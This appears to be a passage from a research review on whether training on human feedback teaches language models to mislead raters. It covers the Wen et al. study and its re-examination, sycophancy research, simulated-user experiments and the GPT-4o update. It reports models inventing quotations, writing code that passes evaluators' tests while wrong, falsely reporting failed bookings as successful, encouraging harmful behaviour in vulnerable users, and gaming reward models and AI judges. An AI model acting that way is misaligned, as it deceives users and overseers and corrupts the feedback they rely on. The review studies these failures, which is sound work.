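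The policies were Llama 2 for the questions and DeepSeek-Coder for the programs, each with about 7 billion parameters. After each policy had learned to imitate examples, Wen and colleagues optimized it with PPO. For QuALITY, they did this separately with two reward models. The task-specific reward model learned to imitate human verdicts on answers and arguments from an earlier study of AI debate, in which judges had no time limit. The general reward model learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two models and pick the better answer. For APPS, the reward was the two-test rule.

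Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, then judged the QuALITY answers, with three minutes for each and the passage on the screen. Ten students judged the APPS programs, with ten minutes for each and the option to run their own tests. Wen and colleagues had already dropped the weakest recruits after a training phase (10 of 45 for QuALITY, 10 of 20 for APPS), including people who agreed with everything or pasted in what looked like chatbot output, so the remaining evaluators were probably more careful than ordinary crowdworkers. For each comparison, they judged both policies' answers to the same 250 questions. No evaluator saw the same question twice or knew which policy had written an answer.

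Evaluators rated their confidence that an answer was correct at 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. Only ratings above 50% counted as approval, so a rating of 50% ("unsure") counted as rejection.

### More approval, nearly all of it for wrong answers

Approval rose in all three settings while correctness barely changed. The error rate is the share of all answers that evaluators judged wrongly, and the false positive rate is the share of wrong answers they approved.

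| Setting | Change in approval | Error rate, before → after | False positive rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS, two-test reward | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

(The paper's formulas for both rates name R-train where they must mean R-human, because the results come from people.)

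Each question had two options, so random guessing would give an error rate of 50%. Before RLHF, the QuALITY evaluators' error rate was 41–43%, so three minutes with the passage had helped them only a little. After RLHF with the task-specific reward, their error rate rose above 50%.

These figures also show where the new approvals went. Approved answers are either right or wrong, and errors are either wrong answers approved or right answers rejected. If we add the approval rate to the error rate, we count the approved wrong answers twice and every right answer once. Therefore

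share of answers that are wrong and approved = (approval + error rate − correctness) / 2

With the general reward, approval rose by 9.4 points, the error rate rose by 7.4 and correctness fell by 1.8, so approvals of wrong answers rose by 9.3 points and approvals of right answers by 0.1. If correctness didn't change in the other two settings, approvals of wrong answers rose by about 14 points on APPS, again accounting for the whole increase in approval. With the task-specific reward, they rose by about 11 points, and approvals of right answers fell by about 5. A two-point shift in correctness would change these estimates by only one point.

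Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rate only on questions that both policies got wrong. On QuALITY, each question had only two options, so both policies had chosen the same wrong answer. The comparison was therefore very closely controlled, because evaluators saw the same question, passage and answer for both policies, and only the argument differed.

The sample is modest, at about 100 such questions per setting. If we treat the judgments as independent, the two QuALITY increases are about 3.5 standard errors and the APPS increase is about 2.7. Wen and colleagues also compared each evaluator's error rate on the two policies, to check whether a few easily misled evaluators had produced the result. The error rate rose for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward (p = 0.003), 76% with the general reward (p = 0.003) and 90% on APPS (p = 0.049). The APPS result is borderline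 because only ten people judged programs.

### Did evaluators stop trying?

Wen and colleagues checked whether evaluators put less effort into judging the trained policy's answers. On APPS, evaluators put in slightly more effort, spending 558 seconds per program instead of 540 and writing slightly more tests, with greater variety. On QuALITY, they used the full three minutes for both policies. This is a weaker check, because differences in effort can't show up in time spent when evaluators always reach the limit. The limit was also tight, since reading 5,000 tokens at an ordinary pace takes about 15 minutes.

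The evidence on confidence is harder to use because the payments encouraged evaluators to overstate it. After RLHF, QuALITY evaluators approved more wrong answers with 100% confidence, and APPS evaluators approved more wrong programs with 75% confidence. On APPS, a verdict given with full confidence earned $9 if correct and $1 if wrong, a verdict at 75% earned $4 or $2, and "unsure" earned $2. An evaluator with no idea whether a program worked would therefore earn an average of $5 by claiming certainty, $3 by claiming 75% and $2 by admitting doubt. Wen and colleagues warn that the confidence figures aren't true probabilities.

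To test whether the flawed rewards were responsible, Wen and colleagues trained control policies directly on T, rewarding correct choices on QuALITY and programs that passed every test on APPS. They then had people judge 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had with the flawed rewards.

This is good evidence on APPS. The evaluators also became better calibrated, and if the control used the same training settings apart from the reward, the two-test rule is the natural explanation for the difference. The QuALITY control is harder to interpret because rewarding only the choice of option removed both the rater errors in the reward and any reward for good arguments. The arguments were unconvincing, and many evaluators chose "unsure", which counts as rejection. The false positive rate would therefore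 be low even if a correct reward for arguments would have made wrong answers more persuasive.

### What made the wrong answers convincing

Evaluators also explained their verdicts. On QuALITY, both policies invented evidence, but the starting policy's inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and evaluators noticed. The trained policy's inventions were more convincing. For a question about redirecting funds to open-access journals, it supported the wrong option with a made-up quotation full of economic statistics, and the evaluator cited the statistics in agreeing. The starting policy also sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other. The trained policy was more consistent, and its reasoning errors were harder to see.

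On APPS, the trained policy's wrong programs could pass every test an evaluator wrote, typically three to five, while the starting policy's wrong programs usually failed the first. In one case, an evaluator accepted the trained policy's program because it passed all of their tests, even though it passed only 26.8% of the full test suite and the starting policy's program passed 58.3%. The starting policy's program had its logic in a clearly separated function, which made its error easy to find. The trained policy's wrong programs generally had fewer such functions and more tangled control flow.

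The trained policy's programs also contained fewer of the lines that evaluators look at first. In one problem, the program must determine whether a cinema clerk can give change to everyone in a queue. The starting policy's program accessed the two previous customers without checking that there were two, and the evaluator spotted the likely crash. The trained policy's program was incorrect, but it had no such line and passed five of the evaluator's tests.

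Wen and colleagues suggest that models may learn to predict and exploit the tests people write. Selection alone could explain why the code passes the tests, because the evaluators wrote simple ones. It doesn't explain as easily why the code is tangled, because the two-test rule gives no extra reward for code that is hard to read.

Wen and colleagues also tested whether a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, could detect the problem. Earlier researchers had used one on a "sleeper agent", the model fine-tuned to write flawed code when it sees a trigger. Their probe scored 99.3% at separating bad behavior from good, where guessing scores 50%. On the trained APPS policy, Wen and colleagues' best probe did little better than guessing. They conclude that detectors developed on I-Sophistry may fail on U-Sophistry. But we would also expect the probe to fail if the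 policy was simply making mistakes. A sleeper agent behaves differently when the trigger is present, which gives a probe a difference to detect, but ordinary programming mistakes may leave no comparable trace.

### A policy that couldn't know the answer

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll had planned to extend this work to AI feedback. They started by rerunning the QuALITY experiment with the general reward, and like Wen and colleagues they saw the proxy reward rise while accuracy fell slightly. But their trained policies chose the same letter about 98% of the time, always A in some runs and always B in others. The starting policy that Wen and colleagues had released already chose B 88.5% of the time, which its creators hadn't known. Chandna and colleagues went through the code to find out why, and presented the results at the ICLR 2026 conference in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to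 Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*

Chandna and colleagues found that the code cut the text given to the policy to 482 tokens, less than a tenth of an average passage. They asked GPT-4o whether each shortened story still contained enough to settle the question unambiguously. GPT-4o judged that 88.6% of the training examples and 86.4% of the validation examples did not. These figures depend on one model's judgment, though GPT-4o answered 92–95% of the questions correctly when it had the full story. The standard was also strict, and a passage that fails it may still contain hints.

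Even so, the policy had very little room to improve. It started at about 52%, and it would score about 57% on the validation questions if it answered correctly whenever the shortened story sufficed and guessed otherwise. The setup therefore mostly explains why correctness barely moved on QuALITY, and the result is weak evidence about RLHF.

The reward models had even less information, because they scored each argument using only the question, the two options and the argument itself, with none of the story. Two equally plausible arguments for opposite options would get similar scores, whatever the story said. When a policy that can't find the right answer is trained on these scores, it can raise its reward only by writing arguments that sound better.

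The source of the task-specific labels may have made this worse. In the debate study, judges also lacked the full story, but a tool showed them whether each quotation really appeared in it, and in some versions they heard an opponent's case. Quotations were therefore useful evidence. A reward model fitted to such verdicts could learn to associate quoting with being right, and without the tool, a policy could invent quotations unchecked.

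Chandna and colleagues complain that the original paper didn't mention any of this, and the complaint is mostly fair. An appendix table lists the reward models' inputs without the passage, but it also omits the passage from the policy's inputs, although the policy saw the beginning of it. Readers couldn't tell from the table what each model received.

### Rerunning the experiment with full stories

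Chandna and colleagues then repeated the general-reward experiment, giving both the policy and the reward model the full story. Llama 2 can take in only 4,096 tokens, so they switched to Llama 3.1, which can take in 128,000. They also had the policy reason before choosing an option, whereas the original policy had chosen first and argued afterwards. In the new prompts, they described a quotation checker like the one in the debate study and warned that unverified quotations would count against the argument.

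Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it fell slightly, to about 50%. The plot of accuracy during training shows 36% and 70% instead of 49% and 72%. The policy's choices also became fairly evenly divided between A and B.

Because so much had changed at once, they ran an ablation, an experiment that takes out one component to see what it contributes. They kept the new model and prompts but shortened the policy's stories again and hid the story from the reward model. Their results fill three of the four possible combinations:

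| | Story cut for the policy, hidden from the reward model | Full story for both |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original prompts | Accuracy falls slightly, to about 50% | Not run |
| Llama 3.1, new prompts | Accuracy stays close to chance, with no fall | Accuracy rises from 49% to 72% |

The bottom row shows that with full stories, the reward led the policy to give much better answers. This supports the main criticism, and it means the original failure to improve can't be treated as a result about RLHF in general.

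The left column shows that reward hacking, which Chandna and colleagues define as a rise in the proxy reward together with a fall in accuracy, had already disappeared when they changed the model and prompts, even though the stories were still missing. This undercuts their claim that the reward hacking in the original experiment was "entirely due" to the missing information. Something about Llama 2 or the old prompts must have contributed too. They didn't test the two separately because each run took eight high-end processors about three days. They argue, reasonably, that the original result is fragile whichever was responsible, but that is a different explanation from the missing information.

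Their definition is also narrower than the failure at issue. Raters can increasingly overrate answers while accuracy stays flat, and Wen and colleagues' hypothesis doesn't require accuracy to fall. In the ablation, a policy with near-chance accuracy and rising reward would still fit that hypothesis.

The largest gap in the rerun is that Chandna and colleagues measured P and T but not H. With no human raters, they don't know whether the remaining wrong answers had become more convincing. Their final policy was still wrong 28% of the time. Suppose its false positive rate had risen from 46.7% to 70.2%, as it did in the original study. Wrong answers that people approve would have fallen from 24% of all answers (0.51 × 0.467) to 20% (0.28 × 0.702). Users would be better off overall, but each remaining error would be harder to catch. The rerun's results are equally compatible with errors becoming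 no more convincing.

### The weaker case against the programming result

Chandna and colleagues also found that the APPS training code cut both the problem description and the policy's program to 384 tokens. They estimate that 30–35% of the prompts lost some of their text. They suspect that the output limit encouraged dense programs, since a program that runs over gets cut off and probably fails. This would help explain the tangled code, which the two-test reward doesn't explain by itself. A policy that can't see the end of a problem may also write complicated code to cover cases it has to guess at.

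They did not retrain any models on APPS, but they would be somewhat surprised if the token limits accounted for most of the effect there. The control run, in which the policy was trained on the full test suite, gives another reason for doubt. That policy misled evaluators far less, so if it worked under the same limits, the limits alone can't explain why evaluators were misled. The limits could still have made the two-test reward easier to exploit.

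But the APPS reward is also the least typical of the three, because Wen and colleagues wrote it by hand instead of fitting it to human comparisons. It shows what happens when P and H have the same blind spot, but not that a reward model trained on real comparisons would have it. The general QuALITY reward did come from real comparisons, and it is the one that Chandna and colleagues showed was working without the story.

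### Bug or design choice?

When Chandna and colleagues first published their findings online in December 2025, they included a reply from the original researchers, who stand by their claim. The original researchers describe their study as a model organism, a deliberately constructed example of a failure that researchers can examine. They say the reward models' flaws were part of the design but the deception wasn't, because nobody prompted the policy to deceive, fine-tuned it on deception or explicitly rewarded it for deceiving people. They also argue that a hackable reward doesn't make the resulting behavior intended, since many ordinary rewards are hackable.

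That point about intent seems right. Chandna and colleagues argue that the study belongs under I-Sophistry, but a bug that nobody noticed is an unintended cause. Their real objection is that the training was unrepresentative, and neither label covers an accident that ordinary developers would avoid.

The reply, however, fits badly with the original paper. Wen and colleagues classed an earlier study as I-Sophistry partly because its researchers crafted flawed rewards. If the flaws in Wen and colleagues' own rewards were also deliberate, the remaining difference is whether the flaws pointed toward a particular kind of misbehavior. That difference is smaller than the phrase "standard, innocuous practices" suggests.

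The reply gives a separate argument for the realism of each kind of missing text. According to the reply, hiding the passage from the reward model simulates people who don't have time to check a long article. This has some support, since the evaluators had three minutes for a passage that takes fifteen to read and initially did only 7–9 points better than chance. But a hurried person can still search the passage for a quotation, which the reward model couldn't do. Wen and colleagues didn't test evaluators without the passage, so nobody can tell how accurate the simulation was.

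They defend shortening the policy's stories on the grounds that truncation is common in popular training software and that many companies lack the computing power for long texts. But truncation keeps the policy from learning the answer however careful its raters are, so this problem has nothing to do with human weakness. A developer with little computing power could instead choose questions about shorter texts, and would have good reason to, since training on questions the model has no way to answer wastes computing power.

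### What survives

Chandna and colleagues agree that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. They say that this is clear in theory and has already happened in deployed systems trained on user feedback. But they doubt that the study shows how strongly the incentive affects models when developers train on feedback from paid annotators, and they think its effect sizes are probably much too large.

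The QuALITY failure lies partly in each of the two gaps. The evaluators had the story and the reward model didn't, so a person could have caught some of what the reward model accepted, such as an invented quotation. That part of the failure lies between P and H, and the obvious remedy is to give the reward model the story. But the evaluators didn't catch enough of it. With the general reward, approval rose by 9.4 points while correctness fell by 1.8, so average H − T rose by 11.2 points. It rose by about 6 points with the task-specific reward and about 14 on APPS.

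The re-examination doesn't remove that increase. The code explains why the policy had an incentive to write more persuasive arguments, and the human study shows that the arguments did persuade people. For the same question and the same wrong option, people who could read the passage approved the trained policy's argument far more often. The arguments could instead have exploited quirks of the reward model that any person would find absurd.

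The QuALITY experiments support the claim that reward training produces errors people find harder to catch when the reward is no higher for right answers than for wrong ones, but is higher for polished arguments than for clumsy ones. The rerun suggests that real training meets this condition less often than the original paper implied, because a policy that can find the right answer may gain more reward by doing so. The condition may still hold for questions that are too hard for both the model and the people judging it, and an average over a whole dataset could hide those cases.

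In the position paper *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue that claims about behavior, its practical effects and its cause need different kinds of evidence. This distinction is useful here, but the paper isn't an independent view of this dispute because Fluri is one of its supervisors. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues also criticize studies that report a single configuration without varying the design. In one of their tests, changing the AI judge and the scoring threshold raised the measured rate of misaligned answers from 3.7% to 12.9%, although the answers were identical.

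By this standard, Wen and colleagues have good evidence that their trained policies misled their evaluators. The evidence that standard RLHF caused this is weak on QuALITY, where missing information is an obvious alternative explanation. On APPS, the control provides better evidence of a cause, but that cause is a hand-written reward rather than standard RLHF. The suggestion that models learned to anticipate their evaluators has the least support, since no experiment varied what the policy believed about its evaluators.

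### How later papers use the result

Many readers accepted the study's conclusions. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) argues that when several answers earn almost the same reward, a small change to the reward can make the best policy switch abruptly. It calls the work of Wen and colleagues "a compelling affirmative answer" to the question of whether this also happens with rewards learned from human feedback. The paper was written in July 2025, five months before the re-examination appeared. But even then, Wen and colleagues' study was weak support for the theory, because it compares policies before and after training and doesn't test whether a small change to the reward makes behavior change abruptly. The missing stories now provide a more ordinary explanation for why approval rose and correctness didn't.

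*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) and *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) still list the study in their references. Papers can still reasonably cite it as evidence that optimized errors can fool people. But it is no longer reasonable to cite the 24-point rise as the effect of standard RLHF without mentioning that the reward model never received the story.

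As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a repeat of the human study. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF increased both evaluators' satisfaction and misleading language, but that comparison doesn't measure how often people approve wrong answers. A direct test could use the policies that Chandna and colleagues trained with full stories. Researchers would collect the questions on which the starting and final policies chose the same wrong option, then show people both policies' arguments for it and give them the passage and three minutes. If people still approved the final policy's arguments much more often, the missing stories couldn't explain the difference.

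## What other evidence points to misled raters?

Wen and colleagues measured approval and correctness before and after training, but some of their training setups were unusual. Other researchers have looked for the same failure in preference datasets, simulated users, a released product and the raters themselves. For each piece of evidence, we can ask what training or selection optimized, how anyone established which answers were good, and whether people approved more bad answers as a result.

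### Do raters like to hear that the user is right?

Sharma, Tong and colleagues found sycophancy in all five chatbots they tested for *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). When a user questioned a correct answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake 98% of the time. To find out whether human feedback was partly responsible, the researchers examined 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which crowdworkers chose between pairs of chatbot answers. They had GPT-4 describe how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, then used a regression to estimate how much each feature affected the choice.

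Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of which answer raters preferred. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also tended to prefer truthful answers. The analysis doesn't distinguish agreeing with a user who is wrong from agreeing, appropriately, with one who is right.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) made that distinction in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They used an AI grader to judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer validated it. The grader agreed with human labels about 92% of the time. They applied it to HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers to their own prompts, and Community Alignment, which has annotators in five countries. In many pairs, the two answers were equally validating. In the rest, raters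 chose the more validating answer 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment.

The preference varied with the kind of claim. The table gives the share of pairs in which raters chose the more validating answer minus the share in which they chose the less validating one, in percentage points.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
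|---|---|---|---|
| Factual and valid | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Moral or interpersonal, contested | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Moral or interpersonal, invalid | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple story that human feedback teaches models to flatter. That is a fair reading of HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, but in Chatbot Arena the largest of these preferences for validation appears where the user was wrong. Its voters had typed the claims themselves, so they were choosing between an answer that backed them and one that didn't. This fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers. It isn't a clean test of that conjecture, because the datasets also differ in topics and models, and some of these cells may contain little more than 100 comparisons.

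A 59–41 preference is nearly as strong as the 60–40 preference that heavy tilting amplified in the earlier example. But that example involved only false beliefs, while the 59% figure covers both true and false ones. Nobody trained a model on these labels to see the effect.

### Optimization sometimes reduced sycophancy

Sharma and colleagues optimized answers against the reward model used to train Claude 2. That reward model had learned from human judgments of helpfulness and AI judgments of harmlessness. They sampled up to 32 answers per prompt from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful, and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of samples grew, the selected answers deferred less to users' mistaken beliefs and less often repeated a user's false claim about who wrote a poem.

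During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, however, the model became more likely to repeat false poem attributions and to praise a text more when the user liked it. The same reward model had reduced one of these behaviors under best-of-n but increased it under reinforcement learning. One possible reason is that best-of-n only reweights answers to the test prompts, while reinforcement learning uses other prompts and what the model learns from them carries over. The starting models also differed. Some sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed.

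Sharma and colleagues came closest to measuring misled raters in a test with 266 common misconceptions. For each one, they asked a model to agree convincingly, sampled 4,096 answers and kept the one a reward model scored highest. Five crowdworkers, who couldn't look anything up, then chose between this answer and one that corrected the user and explained why. They mostly preferred the correction, though less reliably on harder misconceptions.

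The Claude 2 reward model gave similar results when the correction included an explanation, scoring the false answer higher 45% of the time on the hardest group of misconceptions. When the correction had no explanation, the model scored the false answer higher 95% of the time across all the misconceptions. Much of that 95% may therefore reflect a preference for fuller answers rather than for agreement.

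These results, the truthfulness gains of most InstructGPT models, and Chandna and colleagues' rerun with full stories all count against a general claim that feedback training favors convincing errors. The crowdworkers' weaker performance on hard misconceptions still matters, because that is where a user most needs the rater to be right.

### Annotators and users

Unlike the crowdworkers in that test, a user who believes one of the misconceptions has a stake in it. This is only part of the difference between paying someone to judge an answer and recording whether a user liked it.

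Paid annotators apply a standard set by the developer, who writes the instructions and can train or replace people who follow them badly. If an annotator approves a wrong answer, it is usually because they lacked the time, knowledge or information to see the mistake, so more time or better tools should help.

A user's thumbs-up shows that an answer pleased them. Users haven't agreed to assess anything, and they may enjoy flattery they know is exaggerated. Approval (H) then exceeds true quality (T) although nobody has been misled, and better fact-checking tools wouldn't change that. Users do have an advantage over annotators in knowing what they meant by the question, which InstructGPT's labelers had to guess. They may also find out later whether the advice worked, but a click made seconds after reading the answer can't reflect that.

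Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can learn to exploit only weaknesses that most annotators share. But it often has a lot of information about the user, from the conversation or from stored memories. Annotators who chat with the model themselves, as some did for HH-RLHF, are in between.

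### Training on simulated thumbs-up clicks

Williams and colleagues tested what this difference can lead to. They started with a safety-trained Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters and used language models to simulate its users. After each round of conversations, they trained the model on those that the simulated users had rated especially high or low.

In one setting, the assistant tries to book a ticket and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant admitted the error. Within a few rounds, the assistant was claiming that bookings had succeeded. This setting is much like the hidden CUDA failure that Lang and colleagues analyzed, but it uses a real language model instead of a table of values. The truth is also easy to establish, because the booking failed.

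Williams and colleagues then had another AI model screen the conversations and remove problematic ones from the training data. The assistant stopped lying about bookings but began talking users out of booking, which is harder to detect.

They also studied a therapy chatbot whose users wanted approval for harmful behavior, such as drug use. Most simulated users rewarded good advice. Even when only 2% rewarded encouragement of the harmful behavior, the chatbot learned to encourage those users and to advise the others properly. It could identify the users who rewarded encouragement by their background descriptions, which suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot.

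Selection can produce this targeting without any plan to find vulnerable people. The targeting also makes the problem hard to detect. A developer who reads 100 random conversations has a 13% chance of seeing none from the vulnerable 2%. The chatbot also scored no differently from the starting model on Sharma and colleagues' sycophancy tests.

The experiment involved no real users, so it shows what training does with a given weakness but can't show how common that weakness is. Williams and colleagues conceded that one of their other settings is unrealistic. They cited Wen and colleagues' study as evidence from real people, and thought it probably understated the danger from users. Carroll later co-wrote the re-examination that cast doubt on that study.

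### The GPT-4o update

A later case involved real users. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, the company had concluded that something was wrong, and it began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on May 2. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to memory and data freshness. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

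Before the launch, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared it with the old one, using measures such as clicks and side-by-side preferences. The users seemed to like it. The company's standard evaluations also looked good, but none of those used for launch decisions measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI launched the update based on the users' reaction and later called this the wrong decision.

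This is the best evidence that optimizing for real users' approval can make that approval diverge from the developer's standard. The testers who had studied that standard noticed a problem that didn't show up in the users' ratings. The failure is in H − T, because the users' verdicts were favorable and a more accurate model of those verdicts wouldn't have helped.

But we don't know whether users approved more false answers, because OpenAI published no count of them. Users may simply have liked being flattered. OpenAI also called its diagnosis an early assessment and described no experiment that isolated the effect of the thumbs-up signal. Memory may also have contributed to the sycophancy. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a short profile of the user directly before the message, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models, without any further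 training. OpenAI says it has seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but has no evidence of a broad effect.

### Unreliable raters aren't necessarily exploitable

Two studies from 2026 examine the raters without training a language model. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) used a psychology experiment known as choice blindness. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF. After four of these comparisons, Wu showed them the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it, and asked them to justify the choice. They did not object to 182 of the 200 swaps (91%).

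Participants' justifications suggest less confusion than that figure does. In about a third of the swaps, people's reasons matched the answer they had originally chosen, so they may have been recalling it. In another third, their reasons were too vague to match either answer. People clearly defended the content of the swapped answer in only 21% of the swaps. The swap also came after the choice, so an ordinary labeling system would already have recorded the original preference. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, which is more direct evidence of unreliability. None of this establishes which answers were better, or whether raters favored the worse ones.

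Wu also measured what unreliable labels do to a reward model. Suppose that raters choose an answer with probability q, and that a random share f of the labels is then reversed. The recorded preference becomes

½ + (1 − 2f)(q − ½)

If 70% of raters prefer an answer and a fifth of the labels are flipped at random, 62% of the labels still favor it. The majority shrinks as more labels are flipped, but it still favors the same answer until half are flipped, when the labels no longer show which answer raters prefer.

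The experimental results were consistent with this. Wu flipped different shares of the HH-RLHF labels, trained a reward model on each version and used each model to choose the best of up to 64 answers. A reward model trained on the original labels served as the gold standard. Selection raised the gold score by 0.335 with clean labels and by almost nothing with half the labels flipped, but even then it didn't make the answers worse. Flipping labels made the reward models less confident but didn't make them confidently wrong more often.

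Training can exploit raters only if their errors favor some recognizable kind of answer. A rater who always picks the longer answer is perfectly consistent but very easy to exploit, while no style of answer has an advantage with a rater who picks at random. Random errors can still do harm indirectly. The reward model trained on labels of which half had been randomly flipped tended to rank longer answers higher, with a rank correlation of 0.39. Labels flipped at that rate carry no information about length, so the tendency must have come from the model or its training. That would be a proxy failure, even though it appeared because the labels were bad.

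Experts can also disagree in a consistent way. In Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, three certified psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot answers to invented messages about mental health. They rated eight factors on five-point scales, after a 90-minute session to align their standards. The researchers calculated the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in ratings that comes from differences between answers instead of differences between raters. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, and values below 0.40 count as poor. Disagreement was especially high for answers about suicide and self-harm. (The paper's text calls these the worst category, but its table puts hallucinations very slightly higher.)

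The psychiatrists disagreed most about whether an answer made the chatbot's limits clear. One gave 92% of the answers a 2 on this factor. When a colleague gave a 4, this psychiatrist gave a 2 in 96% of cases. Interviews showed that the stricter psychiatrist wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI, while the other was satisfied if the answer recommended professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

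The two psychiatrists were applying different standards, and neither had been misled. The study therefore has no agreed T for judging either of them wrong, and averaging their scores would produce a standard that neither holds. But a model could exploit their disagreement in a way it couldn't exploit random noise. A model trained on the stricter psychiatrist's ratings could probably earn a higher score by adding one sentence about being an AI, without giving better advice.

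### AI judges, rubrics and tests

Many developers now have a language model grade answers against a rubric, a list of criteria, each worth points. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models the judge's score as the true reward, plus a bias that depends on the answer, plus noise. Reward hacking occurs when training increases the bias instead of the true reward. Because the formula has only one bias term, it can't separate mistakes peculiar to the AI judge from mistakes that people would also make.

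We can tell the two failures apart by imagining a careful person who grades the same answer with the same rubric. If that person would not award the points, the AI judge made a mistake, which is a proxy failure. If the person would have to award the points even though the work is bad, the rubric is at fault. This is an evaluator failure in a broad sense, because human graders who followed the rubric would also reward bad work.

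*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites work by He and colleagues in which models learned to add long evaluations of their own answers, which fooled the AI graders. A careful person would check the answer instead of trusting the attached evaluation, so this looks like a proxy failure. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites Mahmoud and colleagues for a case in which the rubric was at fault, because policies met the letter of it while the overall quality of their answers fell.

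AI judges seem vulnerable to persuasion. Wu asked 13 AI models to choose between two answers, then told them that the answer they hadn't chosen was much better and asked them to reconsider. The median model accepted this suggestion 91% of the time. Self-praise in an answer may have a similar effect, although Wu didn't test this.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a controlled experiment on faulty rubrics. They selected 20 values likely to make an AI judge favor sycophancy, including supportiveness and social harmony. For each value, they had Claude write one rubric emphasizing it and another emphasizing its opposite. The instructions never mentioned sycophancy, but the social-harmony rubric rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

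They then trained a small Llama model on each rubric and tested it on messages whose claims they had already checked. After 1,000 steps, models trained to emphasize the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for their opposites. The difference had grown from 0.3 points at step 10, and by the end it was in the same direction for all 20 values. The effect is modest given that these values were chosen to produce it, and 20 randomly chosen values gave differences in both directions. The judges were following their rubrics, so a more accurate judge would not have solved the problem.

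Using a better AI judge as the gold standard has the same weakness as using a gold reward model. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracks the gap between the training judge's scores and those of a stronger judge from another model family, and acknowledges that the stronger judge isn't ground truth. It argues that a fixed bias in either judge can't create or hide a growing gap. This is true of a constant added to every score. But suppose both judges add 0.1 to any answer containing a list, and training raises the share of such answers from 20% to 80%. The average bias rises from 0.02 to 0.08 in both sets of scores without changing the gap between them.

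Software tests can also fail in both ways. The program described earlier, which stores the answers to two fixed tests, is a proxy failure. In Wen and colleagues' study, wrong programs passed the evaluators' own tests, which is an evaluator failure.

### How the evidence compares

None of the work in this table combines training on real human feedback with an independent measure of truth and human verdicts from before and after training.

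| Evidence | What training or selection optimized | Measure of truth | Did people approve more wrong answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues, best-of-n and reinforcement learning | A reward model trained on human and AI judgments | Known facts and authors for some tests | Not measured; sycophancy rose on some tests and fell on others |
| Sharma and colleagues, misconceptions | A reward model's score, to make false answers persuasive | A list of known misconceptions | Mostly preferred the truth, less reliably on hard items |
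| Bhattacharjee and colleagues, preference data | Nothing | An AI grader | No before-and-after test; preference for validating invalid claims varied by dataset |
| Bhattacharjee and colleagues, rubrics | An AI judge's scores | Claims checked in advance | No people took part |
| Williams and colleagues | Simulated users' clicks | Known booking errors; an AI judge elsewhere | No people took part |
| OpenAI, GPT-4o update | Several signals, including real users' clicks | No systematic measure; some expert impressions | Users liked the new version, but OpenAI published no count of wrong answers |
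| Wu | Reward models trained on flipped labels | A reward model trained on the original labels | Not measured |
| Jafari and colleagues | Nothing | None; the experts disagreed about the standard | Not measured |
| *Rubric Dropout* | An AI judge's scores | A stronger AI judge | No people took part |

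## What should developers measure and change?

A developer can narrow the proxy–gold gap by fitting a better reward model or by training less hard against it. Narrowing the rater–truth gap requires better judgments from the people or tools that supply the labels. The training score, P, rises during training whichever gap is growing, so a developer can't use it to choose between these remedies.

### Keeping the reward close to the raters

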